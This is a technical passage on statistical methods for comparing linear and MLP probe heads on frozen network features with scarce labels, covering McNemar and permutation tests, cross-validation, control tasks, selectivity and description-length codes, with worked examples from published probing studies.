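Testing both heads on the same examples makes the comparison somewhat more reliable, because the heads tend to fail on the same difficult examples. Even then, a small validation set often fails to identify the better head. Suppose there are two classes, the MLP head's true accuracy is 80%, the linear head's is 75%, and they disagree on 20% of inputs. On 20 validation examples, the MLP head scores higher 60% of the time, ties 18% of the time, and scores lower 22% of the time. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result requires more than 600 test examples.

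Tuning biases the comparison towards the head with more settings to try. If ten settings all have a true accuracy of 80% and make their errors independently, the highest of their scores on 20 validation examples will average about 93%. Real settings make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but an MLP head with 50 settings still has more chances of a lucky score than a linear head with five.

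Wrong validation labels make differences in accuracy harder to detect. If a random quarter of the labels in a two-class task are wrong, a true accuracy gap of 4 points shrinks to 2 on average, and detecting it takes about four times as many examples.

### Getting more out of the same labels

With 40 labelled examples, setting aside a fifth for validation gives only eight to validate on, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is 14 points. Six-fold cross-validation validates on all 40, since each of the six groups gets its predictions from a head trained on the other five. This lowers the standard error to roughly 6 points, though the estimate is approximate because the six training sets overlap and the heads' errors are therefore not independent.

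Related examples, such as two scans of one patient, must stay in the same group. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the study of truth signals in medical question answering, pairs every question with a right and a wrong answer and keeps both answers on the same side of the split. Otherwise a head could do well by recognising the question.

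Repeating cross-validation with new random splits averages out the luck of the split, but not the luck of having these 40 examples rather than 40 others. A researcher with a large labelled dataset can do better by drawing many small training sets from it and testing every head on the same large test set. If the MLP head leads by 1 point on average and the lead varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3 points, ten draws give a standard error of 0.95, which is too large to tell which head is better. Thirty-six draws reduce the standard error to 0.5. This method shows which head is better on average for training sets of that size, but someone with a single training set still has to guess whether theirs is typical.

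Nested cross-validation removes the bias from tuning. An outer loop holds out one group at a time, and an inner loop runs cross-validation on the remaining examples to choose the settings. The held-out group isn't used to choose them, so its score isn't inflated. With six outer folds, five inner folds and ten settings, this takes 6 × (5 × 10 + 1) = 306 fits per head, which is usually quick on stored features. The final head comes from running the inner loop once on all the labelled examples.

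The medical study measured what happens without this separation. The researchers trained linear probes at every second layer of four language models, using shuffled labels so that there was nothing to learn. Averaged over all layers, the AUC was 0.488, close to chance. When they used the test data to pick the best layer for each model and writing style, the average rose by about 7 points to about 0.56, and one probe reached 0.62.

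### The exact McNemar test

When two heads classify the same test examples, only the examples that exactly one head gets right help show which is more accurate. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if each of these examples were equally likely to favour either head.

Suppose the heads disagree on 30 of 200 test examples in a two-class task. The MLP head is right on 18 of them and the linear head on 12, a lead of 3 points. If the heads were equally accurate, the split would behave like 30 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 18 or more heads is

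[(30 choose 18) + (30 choose 19) + … + (30 choose 30)]/2³⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven split the other way, gives p ≈ 0.36. More than a third of the time, two equally good heads would differ by at least this much. The split would have to be at least 21 to 9 for p < 0.05.

If the two heads disagree on five or fewer validation examples, the test cannot reach the 0.05 level, because even a 5 to 0 split gives p = 0.0625. With 20 validation examples, heads that disagree on 20% of inputs will typically disagree on four, so the test usually cannot detect a difference.

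A large p-value doesn't show that the heads are equally good. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the MLP head's lead runs from about −2.4 to 8.4 points, so the MLP head could still be usefully better. The test also compares only these two trained heads, and training on a different sample of examples might reverse the result.

McNemar's test works on right and wrong answers, so AUC needs a different test, such as a paired bootstrap. The bootstrap draws a random sample of the test examples with replacement, computes both heads' AUCs on that sample, records the difference, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval.

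### Shuffling the labels of 37 emeralds

With very few labels, it may be unclear whether either head has learned anything. Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when classifying photographs of 37 emeralds in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (fine-grained visual categorisation, or telling very similar categories apart). A certified gemmologist had graded 21 stones as free of visible flaws, nine as moderately flawed and seven as heavily flawed.

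They used frozen features from four image networks of the same size and design, each pretrained differently. For each network, they ran leave-one-out cross-validation, training on 36 stones and predicting the remaining one, until they had held out each of the 37 stones once. They computed an AUC for each grade against the other two and averaged the three AUCs.

Hackett and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times, reshuffling the grades among the stones each time, to see how high that average could get by chance. The p-value is the fraction of shuffled runs with an AUC at least as high as the real one. The table shows the results for logistic regression and XGBoost, a nonlinear method that sums the outputs of many small decision trees. The study did not include an MLP head.

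| Features | Logistic AUC | p | XGBoost AUC | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on ImageNet labels | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.604 | 0.121 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.735 | 0.011 | 0.706 | 0.021 |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 0.636 | 0.053 | 0.713 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3 | 0.625 | 0.079 | 0.470 | 0.439 |
| Random numbers | 0.474 | not given | 0.689 | not given |

The AUC of 0.625 is weak evidence of even modest success, because 79 of the 1,000 shuffled runs did at least as well. The last row is more worrying because XGBoost reached 0.689 on random numbers, only 0.024 below its best result on real features. Judging by the p-values of the neighbouring XGBoost results, a score that high would occur by chance perhaps 3% of the time. Hackett and colleagues sensibly treat the nonlinear results as suggestions for further work.

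Accuracy would have been a poor guide here. Always guessing "free of visible flaws" gets 21 of the 37 stones right. Logistic regression also got 21 right on random numbers, 22 on the best network's features, and only 18 on SigLIP 2's, even though SigLIP 2's AUC was far above that of the random numbers.

The permutation test also corrects for a bias in leave-one-out. Removing a flawless stone leaves slightly fewer flawless stones in the training set, so the head's prediction shifts slightly toward the wrong class every time. On pure noise, this tends to push the AUC below 0.5. The shuffled runs have the same bias, so the comparison remains fair. The correction is complete only if each shuffled run repeats every step that used the labels, including the choice of weight decay or layer.

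A permutation test of this kind checks whether a single head beats chance, so it can't show which of two heads is better. With MAE features, p was 0.053 for logistic regression and 0.023 for XGBoost, but neither p-value comes from a comparison of the two. A direct test would convert each classifier's scores to ranks, swap the two classifiers' ranks at random for about half the stones, recompute the difference in AUC, and repeat this many times.

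Running many tests also produces false positives. Hackett and colleagues report 20 p-values, including those for two further classifiers and a set of hand-designed features. If none of the features carried information about the grades, about one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance. Eight did, so some of the features are almost certainly informative, but any single result near 0.02 is weak evidence.

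### A study of 113 datasets

Evidence from other tasks can help when a task has too few labels of its own. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison on language-model features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a feature vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number stands for one recognisable concept. The paper tests whether probes trained on these lists beat probes trained on the original features, and so includes a large-scale test of ordinary methods.

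The study used 113 two-class datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, whether a message is spam, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. The features were the 3,584 numbers that the language model Gemma-2-9B computes at its 20th layer for the last token of the text. Training sets came in 20 sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples. Even the largest had fewer examples than features, so a linear head should be able to fit any labels perfectly at every size. The test sets averaged 1,945 examples and had at least 100.

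There were five baseline methods, with ten settings for each:

- logistic regression, with C from 0.00001 to 100,000
- logistic regression without a penalty, on between 1 and 100 of the highest-variance directions
- nearest neighbours, which classifies an input by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost
- an MLP with one to three hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLU units

The way they chose among the settings depended on the number of training examples:

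| Training examples | Rule for choosing settings |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Highest AUC on the training examples themselves |
| 4 to 12 | Cross-validation, leaving out two examples at a time |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | Train on 80%, validate on the other 20% |

They then picked the method with the highest validation AUC and measured its AUC on the untouched test set. They repeated this with the sparse-autoencoder probes added to the candidates. The change in test AUC shows how much a practitioner would gain from having the extra method, including the losses from sometimes choosing it wrongly. The same design would suit the choice between a linear and an MLP head.

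With 1,024 training examples, or the whole dataset if it was smaller, logistic regression had the highest test AUC more often than any other baseline. This is good evidence for making it the default, though counting first places doesn't show how far behind the MLP was.

The search also put the MLP at a disadvantage. Ten settings cover logistic regression's single constant well, but the MLP had 225 possible combinations of depth, width, learning rate and weight decay, and the search sampled only ten. The MLP's weight decay was also never strong. The setting names match scikit-learn's, and if the MLP came from that library, its strongest penalty was ten million times weaker than logistic regression's strongest. The two penalties act on different weights, so this ratio overstates the practical difference, but such weak regularization would probably hurt the MLP most on the smallest training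 sets.

The paper doesn't separately compare logistic regression with the MLP at small training sizes. Its results for scarce data compare the best baseline with and without the sparse-autoencoder probes, which brought no average improvement at any training size. Readers can make the missing comparison with *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a software package based on the study's code, which has a setting for scarce data and saves results for each dataset and method.

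### Ties at perfect validation scores

At the smallest training sizes, Kantamneni and colleagues found that most methods had a perfect validation AUC, so validation could not separate them. Such ties were almost inevitable. With two or three examples, the selection rule used training AUC, which nearly any flexible method can make perfect. With four examples, two per class, only four held-out pairs contain both classes, and each of these has an AUC of 0 or 1 unless the scores tie. Without tied scores, the average can take only five values, which is too few to rank 50 combinations of method and setting.

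Kantamneni and colleagues had decided to break ties in favour of sparse-autoencoder probes, so their procedure picked these probes for most of the smallest training sets. The selection counts therefore don't show that sparse autoencoders are best when data are scarce, because a rule that favoured MLPs would have made MLPs look just as good.

The problem persists with slightly larger training sets. Just above 128 examples, the rule switches from cross-validation to a single split, so the number of validation predictions drops from 128 to about 26. With 13 examples of each class, an estimate of a true AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 6 points. Cross-validation would have been better up to a few hundred examples, at least for methods that are quick to fit.

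*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, describes how this kind of noise misled the researchers. On some very noisy datasets, sparse-autoencoder probes seemed to win when the researchers compared the highest test AUC for each method. When they chose by validation AUC instead, they could not reliably tell which method was better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

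### What other comparisons suggest

In most smaller comparisons, logistic regression is hard to beat. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which trains probes to separate true statements from false ones, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, ahead of MLP probes. *PMLBmini* (2024) covers 44 two-class datasets of at most 500 examples, though these are ordinary tables rather than frozen features. Neural networks and automated model search often failed to beat logistic regression on them by an appreciable margin.

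The quality of the linear fit still matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reuses 12 of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets with the same language model. On those datasets, the earlier study's logistic regression had a median AUC of 0.944, while the newer paper's own linear probe reached only 0.814. The best new probe design beat the stronger baseline by about 3 points on average.

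An MLP can sometimes do much better than a linear probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a language model's features, taken before it begins to answer, to predict whether its answer will be correct. For most models, an MLP probe brought little or no improvement. But for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, running at its high reasoning setting, the MLP's AUC was 0.76 and the linear probe's was 0.64. A few hundred test examples would be enough to confirm a gap that large, and such evidence would justify choosing the MLP over the default linear head.

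### Validation data that don't resemble later inputs

Validation examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and share their quirks. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the logistic probe responded mainly to punctuation. A random validation split has the same pattern, so a head that learns it gets a better validation score.

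Kantamneni and colleagues used logistic regression, instead of choosing a method by validation, when they expected the validation data to be misleading, as with corrupted labels or test texts in another language. They chose it because it had done best elsewhere.

The medical study shows how the choice of head can depend on the inputs. The researchers took 500 exam questions and had a language model rewrite each in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical-note shorthand, and casual internet writing. They trained probes on 400 questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, which gave 800 statements for training and 200 per style for testing.

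The MLP's AUC was on average 0.037 higher than logistic regression's. Their confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of language model and style, and the researchers concluded that the MLP found no meaningful extra signal. That conclusion is a little too strong because, as they note, overlapping intervals don't show that two results are equal. Both probes scored the same statements, so a paired bootstrap would have been more sensitive. A breakdown by style, under a slightly different test procedure, shows an average gain in all four styles, from 0.011 to 0.039. A small real advantage seems more likely than none, although the 16 combinations share the same questions and so aren't independent confirmations.

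The researchers also tried a simpler method than logistic regression. They averaged the features of the true statements and those of the false ones, then scored each new statement by its position along the line between the two averages. On textbook questions, this did about 2 points worse than logistic regression. On clinical notes, the style on which the textbook-trained probes did worst, the simpler method did 7 points better on average, and it did better for all four language models. Someone who had validated only on textbook questions would have chosen logistic regression, the worse probe for clinical notes.

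The researchers suggest that the L2 penalty tied the logistic probe too closely to textbook prose, but the penalty seems more likely to have loosened that tie. When classes are equally common, logistic regression approaches the simpler probe as the penalty grows. The researchers fixed C at 1. A stronger penalty might have brought much of the same improvement on clinical notes, and might also have changed the comparison with the MLP.

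Changes in the data mattered more than the choice of head. The linear probe lost about 10 points on average when the style changed, and 21 on questions from a different medical exam. Training on the same number of questions, mixed across all four styles, recovered about 6 points on the three unfamiliar styles. A few labels from the setting where the head will be used may therefore help more than a hidden layer.

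A good AUC doesn't guarantee good decisions in a new setting either, because decisions also need a threshold. For one language model in the medical study, the best threshold on the probe's probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set linear probes for harmful prompts to flag 1% of harmless ones, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons.

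### Which head should win a tie

When the two heads tie on validation accuracy, the linear head is the better choice because it has fewer settings to tune, its training has no bad local minima, and it is easier to check.

One objection is that waiting for statistical significance is too cautious. If only accuracy matters and both heads are equally easy to use, the best choice is whichever is more likely to be better, even if p is 0.36. That is true, but the estimate should include what is known from other tasks. Suppose that, for well-fitted heads on similar tasks, the difference averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2 points. The validation set shows the MLP head 5 points ahead, with a standard error of 10 points, about right for 20 examples. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives a best estimate of

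5 × 2²/(2² + 10²) ≈ 0.2 points.

Given the apparent 5-point lead, the best estimate of the true lead is a fifth of a point. With 620 examples, the standard error would be about 1.8 points and the best estimate 2.8 points, which could well justify the MLP head. If there is a particular reason to expect a nonlinear pattern, the assumed spread of true differences should be wider, which makes the estimate larger for the same apparent lead.

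A procedure for the whole choice could run as follows:

1. Before training, decide how large a gain would justify the MLP head, for example 2 points, and commit to choosing the linear head in a tie.
2. Collect test examples that resemble the inputs the head will meet in use, and keep related examples together. With fewer than a few hundred labels, use nested cross-validation instead of a separate test set.
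3. With a dozen labels or fewer, don't try to choose. Fit logistic regression with a strong penalty fixed in advance.
4. With more, give both heads the same folds and a similar number of settings, including strong weight decay for the MLP head. If two settings tie, take the one with the stronger penalty.
5. If it is unclear whether either head has learned anything, run a permutation test that repeats the whole selection each time.
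6. Compare the two heads on the same held-out examples. Use the exact McNemar test for accuracy on a separate test set, or a paired bootstrap for AUC. With cross-validated predictions, treat either result as approximate and check that the lead survives new random folds.
7. Choose the MLP head if its lead is at least the gain set in step 1 and chance is an unlikely explanation. With a weaker result, shrink the lead as in the calculation above, and choose the MLP head only if what remains still reaches that gain. Otherwise choose the linear head.
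8. Refit the chosen head on all the labels except any separate test set, and set its threshold using data from the place where it will work.

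## Testing whether the probe has memorised its task

A probe can do well on new data for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned in pretraining. Hewitt and Liang found this with ELMo, a 2018 language model. They trained an MLP head to name each word's part of speech from the features of ELMo's first layer, and it labelled 97.3% of held-out words correctly. When they instead passed ELMo's word vectors through layers with random weights, the same kind of head still got 97.1%.

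Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a head can do very well at part-of-speech tagging by learning to recognise each word from its features and memorising the word's usual tag. This also works on the test set, because new sentences consist mostly of familiar words. The generalisation gap therefore stays small, and ordinary test accuracy can't reveal this kind of memorising.

Researchers check for memorisation in two ways. A control task measures how well a probe can learn a fixed, arbitrary label for each input. Description length measures how much labelled data a probe needs before it predicts well.

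### Building a control task

Linguists distinguish word types from tokens. "The dog chased the cat" has five tokens but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. Hewitt and Liang's tagging data has 45 possible tags, and they built the control task from it as follows:

1. List every word type in the data.
2. Draw one tag at random for each type, with roughly the same tag frequencies as in the real data. "Dog" might become a preposition and "the" a past-tense verb.
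3. Give every token its type's random tag, in the training and test sets alike, whatever the context.
4. Train a new head on the same frozen features with the same settings, using the random tags as labels.
5. Subtract its test accuracy from the test accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

Knowing that "dog" and "cat" behave alike doesn't help the head, because their random tags are unrelated. It has to learn the tag of each word type separately, and it can only guess the tags of types that never occurred in training. If 95% of test tokens have a type that occurred in training, and guessing gets 10% of the others right, the highest expected accuracy is 95.5%.

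The random rule must suit the task. Hewitt and Liang also trained heads to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, such as the verb that a subject depends on. For the control, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

### How the linear and MLP heads compared

These are Hewitt and Liang's results for tagging with features from ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

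| Head | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions of the features | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear head on real tags, but more than 21 points better at memorising random ones. Its small advantage on real tags is therefore poor evidence of a nonlinear pattern in the features. Low selectivity shows that the MLP could have used a dictionary for the real tags, not that it did. The linear head could also have used one, to a lesser extent, since it learned most of the random tags.

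Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made random tags much harder to learn and lowered accuracy on real ones by only a tenth of a point. The right amount of weight decay also raised selectivity, as did training on fewer sentences. Dropout made the tagging MLPs slightly less selective, and early stopping made little difference to them. Both methods are meant to reduce the generalisation gap, which is already small when a probe can memorise each word's tag and reuse it on the test set.

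The results for grammatical dependencies were more mixed. Early stopping made the MLPs more selective, but training on fewer sentences greatly reduced accuracy. The simplest head for this task was bilinear, scoring a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their features. It reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6, while an MLP with one hidden layer reached 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7.

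After Hewitt and Liang chose weight decay with selectivity in mind, the bilinear head was slightly ahead, at 91.0% against 90.5%. But an MLP with two hidden layers still reached 92.8%, with a selectivity of 3.0. They conclude that a bilinear head cannot extract some information about sentence structure. That seems likely, though the MLP's advantage is now under two points and it has more capacity to memorise.

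### Low selectivity is a different failure from few-shot overfitting

Hewitt and Liang trained on 39,832 sentences, or about 950,000 labelled words. Their large MLP predicted new words as well as the linear head did, so it did not overfit in the usual sense. Low selectivity makes good results on new data hard to interpret. This is a different problem from few-shot overfitting, where results on new data are poor.

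More training data usually reduces overfitting, but it also lets a head memorise labels for more words. When Hewitt and Liang cut the training set to 4,000 or 400 sentences, selectivity on the tagging task rose. A few-shot MLP can therefore have high selectivity only because it has seen too few words for memorisation to help much.

### When the real task is itself a dictionary

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) repeated the comparison on 25 language models and six languages, using linear heads and MLPs with 64 hidden units. One task was to identify a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. On English, the linear heads' accuracy was between about 0.9 and 1.0 in every layer, and their selectivity was around 0.4 to 0.6. On average, the linear heads were more selective than the MLPs.

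The MLPs' lower selectivity is weaker evidence that the extra capacity picks up spurious patterns than Li and Subramani take it to be. When accuracy on the real task is already close to 1, an MLP has almost no room to improve there but plenty on the control task, so its selectivity is likely to be lower even if it uses the same information as the linear head.

Their other task was to name the dictionary form of a word, for example "walk" for "walked". Selectivity was close to zero for both heads at every depth. This is largely to be expected, because a word's spelling nearly determines its dictionary form. The real task therefore relies on looking up each word almost as much as the control task does, so selectivity can't separate the two.

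### When no word recurs in the test set

A control task tests memorisation only if the training and test sets share something to memorise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, recommend reporting control-task baselines, but they describe a control task simply as one with random labels on the inputs. If every input occurs only once and has its own random label, a probe can't learn anything in training that helps on the test set.

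*Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses a control that gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D, then retrains the probe with five-fold cross-validation. The expected accuracy on held-out questions is 25% for any head, however large. Selectivity is therefore just accuracy above chance, and a huge MLP would pass the control as easily as a linear head. Such a control amounts to a single run of a permutation test.

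Subtracting the control score can inflate the result. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) includes tasks about the statistics of short word sequences, with no sequence in both the training and test sets. It scores probes by R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The control R² was negative throughout, so the selectivity (the real score minus the control score) was higher than the real score.

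If no word type occurs in both the training and test sets, memorising each word's label doesn't help the probe on the test set, so the control is unnecessary. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes this argument for probes that count how often a letter occurs in a word. However, an MLP could still learn to compute the answer from simpler features, as in the earlier example of subject and verb, and separating the words wouldn't rule this out because the computation would work on new words too.

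When the data aren't words, random labels can be assigned by some other property that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the internal states of two language models at different positions in their written reasoning, to separate states that lead to success from those that don't. A probe could do fairly well by recognising the position, since some positions succeed more often than others. One control gives every position a fixed random label. A second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other pattern. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

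### Control accuracy also depends on the features

The original argument for control tasks was that only the head can learn random tags, because the network can't have encoded them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by training heads on the same control task using the language model GPT-2 and a copy with randomly reset weights. If the head alone were responsible, its accuracy should be the same on both. On the reset copy, the MLP's accuracy on random tags fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and the linear head's fell from 48.8% to 35.8%.

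This can happen even if the network doesn't encode the random tags, as long as it makes words easy to tell apart. The head can then attach a tag to each word. Control accuracy therefore measures the head and the features together.

Hewitt and Liang had partly anticipated this. Their linear head's accuracy on random tags was about 76% with the untrained layers, 71% with ELMo's first layer and 65% with its second. Memorising was easiest with the untrained layers, the opposite of the GPT-2 result, probably because those layers still received ELMo's trained word vectors. Hewitt and Liang warned that such differences distort comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on real tags than the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but this may only mean that its features make words easier to recognise.

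The objection is much weaker for a comparison of two heads on the same features, because any difference in control accuracy must then come from the heads and how they were trained. This holds only if the inputs are identical. In *Probing via Prompting*, the linear head used only GPT-2's last layer while the MLP used a learned mixture of layers, so the difference between them is not due to the hidden layer alone.

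Negative selectivity doesn't show that the features lack the property either. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports negative selectivity for two measures of sentence structure. Both measures depend heavily on context, while a word's identity is easy to read from the features, so the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Selectivity still rose steadily as the language model trained.

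### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for that label. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.07 bits at 0.95 and 4.3 bits at 0.05. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of classes.

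The receiver would also need the head, and sending its weights would take many bits. The online code avoids this. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without a head. Both sides then train identical heads on those labels, using the same program and random seed, and the sender uses that head to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total is

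L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁),

where pᵢ is the probability that a head trained on the first tᵢ labels gives to all the correct labels in the next block, and the sum runs over the blocks after the first. Every head has to predict labels it has not yet seen, so fitting the training examples perfectly earns nothing in itself.

Suppose there are 64 examples in two classes, and two probes that both end up 95% accurate. Probe A learns quickly and probe B slowly. To keep the calculation simple, suppose each probe's confidence always matches its accuracy. A probe that is 95% accurate then gives its chosen label a probability of 0.95, and its average cost per label is

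0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.286 bits.

| Labels sent | Labels trained on | Accuracy, probe A | Bits, probe A | Accuracy, probe B | Bits, probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | no head | 4.00 | no head | 4.00 |
| 5 to 8 | 4 | 80% | 2.89 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 9 to 16 | 8 | 90% | 3.75 | 60% | 7.77 |
| 17 to 32 | 16 | 95% | 4.58 | 75% | 12.98 |
| 33 to 64 | 32 | 95% | 9.16 | 95% | 9.16 |
| Total | | | 24.4 | | 37.9 |

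Sending the labels without a probe would take 64 bits. Both probes need far fewer, but probe B needs 13.5 bits more than probe A, all of them in the blocks where probe B was still learning. If bits per label were plotted against the number of labels sent, the area under the curve would be the total number of bits.

Voita and Titov interpret part of this total as the bits needed to describe the model. To find that part, they subtract the bits that the final head, trained on all the data, would need to encode all the labels. If that head needs 0.286 bits per label, it needs 18.3 bits for the 64 labels, which leaves about 6 bits for probe A's model and 20 for probe B's. This interpretation was only an intuition until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that the remainder is an upper bound on a suitably defined description length of the trained network.

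Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the weights and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. Training with this code removed unneeded units. On the first layer of ELMo, a head that began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 units in the first and 35 in the second for real tags, but 272 and 260 for random ones. The variational and online codes broadly agreed, and the online code is easier to use because it needs only ordinary training.

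### What the codes showed for different heads

On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units predicted 93.7% of the real tags correctly and 96.3% of the random ones. The random tags are easier here because they never depend on context. The online code was still much shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten combinations of depth and width, the random tags had higher accuracy in eight and a longer code in all ten.

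The code length for the real tags also varied little between MLPs. With features from ELMo's first layer, it ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits, compared with 477 to 790 for random tags. At every width, the code for the real tags was slightly shorter with one hidden layer than with two. Voita and Titov did not test a linear head, so their results don't show whether one would have given a shorter code than the MLPs.

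Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, compared linear heads with MLPs on 19 tasks, using frozen features from 14 image networks. Their code can switch heads as labels accumulate, because the best head for a small dataset is often not the best for a large one. A code restricted to a single head was significantly longer.

On the seven tasks with everyday photographs, the head that the code favoured most over the whole sequence of labels was linear for 13 of the 98 pairs of network and task, and an MLP with one hidden layer for 71. On the other 12 tasks it was never linear, and for counting objects or judging distances and angles it was usually an MLP with several hidden layers.

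This is good evidence that hidden layers can be worth adding, but the datasets had between 2,040 and 663,552 examples, and most predictions came after the first few hundred examples. The heads also trained by gradient descent as the data arrived. The seizure and galaxy studies suggest that a linear head can do badly under such training, so a fully converged logistic regression might have outperformed the hidden-layer heads more often.

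The two checks can be combined. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) proposes that a selective probe should shorten the code for the real task but not for the control. This criterion is too strict when types recur. In Voita and Titov's study, even the random tags took only about a tenth of the bits they would have needed without a probe, because a dictionary mapping each word type to its tag helps to predict them. It makes more sense to compare the two code lengths.

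### Running a control task with a few dozen examples

With a few dozen labels, it is usually best to keep related examples on the same side of every split, which makes a control task unnecessary.

A control task is still possible if each source has several examples. Suppose there are 40 sentences, four for each of ten verbs, and the true label depends only on the verb, with five verbs in each class. The steps are:

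1. Divide the sentences so that every verb occurs in both training and test folds.
2. Give five verbs one random label and five the other.
3. Run the same cross-validation for both heads, with the same search over settings as on the real labels.
4. Repeat with at least 100 random assignments and average the results.

Repetition matters because a random assignment of labels to so few verbs can closely resemble the real one. There are 252 ways to choose five verbs out of ten. In 26 of them, the random labels match the true ones for at least eight verbs, and in another 26 they are the opposite for at least eight. Opposite labels are just as easy to learn from real information, since a head only has to reverse its scores. About one random assignment in five is therefore nearly the same task as the real one.

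The result will still be imprecise. If a head gets 90% on the real labels and 70% on one set of random labels, the standard errors for 40 predictions are 4.7 and 7.2 points. The standard error of the selectivity is then about 8.7 points if the errors are independent. Averaging over many random label assignments mainly reduces the 7.2-point error. A difference as large as the 21 points between Hewitt and Liang's linear head and large MLP might still be detectable, but a 5-point difference would not be.

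The possible range of accuracy on random labels also shrinks when few test words occurred in training. If only 30% did, and guessing is right half the time, no head can be expected to score above 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%. A large MLP and a linear head would both score between 50% and 65%, even if their capacities to memorise were very different. Reporting this ceiling shows whether the control could have detected that difference.

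### Running an online code with a few dozen examples

The block sizes Voita and Titov used are unsuitable for small datasets. Their first block was 0.1% of the data, or about 950 words for the tagging task, and it was sent without any head. With a first block this large, they could not measure what a head learns from a few dozen examples.

With 40 stored feature vectors, refitting the head after every label is practical. The first eight labels can take one bit each, as can any further labels until both classes have appeared. Each label after that adds −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that a head trained on all the earlier ones gives it. This takes at most 32 fits for each ordering of the data. Since the code length depends on the order, it is best to average over perhaps 100 random orders and use the same orders for both heads.

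Both heads need sensible weight decay, fixed in advance or chosen using only the labels already sent. Without it, a head that separates its training data can become extremely confident. If it gives the next correct label a probability of 0.001, that label adds 10 bits to the code, a quarter of the 40 bits needed without a head. With so few labels, a long code may therefore reflect overconfidence more than slow learning. Li, Bornschein and Hutter used label smoothing, which reduces this problem by training heads to give slightly less certain answers.

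A short code can be strong evidence that the features and labels are related. If the labels were fair coin tosses, the probability of saving k bits or more would be at most 2^(−k) for any head, provided the orders and settings were fixed without looking at labels not yet sent. The probability of sending 40 labels in 30 bits or fewer would therefore be at most about 0.001. If the researcher deliberately collected 20 examples of each class, the saving should be measured from 37 bits instead of 40, because there are only about 2³⁷ such labellings.

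Comparing two heads is harder. If their code lengths for each label typically differ by one bit in either direction, and these differences are independent, chance alone shifts the total difference over 32 labels by about √32 ≈ 5.7 bits. As with repeated cross-validation, averaging over random orders of the examples removes only part of this uncertainty.

Splitting the code length into a data part and a model part also stops being useful. A head with little weight decay fits all 40 labels almost perfectly, so the final head can encode them in close to zero bits. Nearly all of the code length then falls in the model part, whether the head is linear or an MLP. The total length is still meaningful because it comes entirely from predictions on labels the head had not seen.

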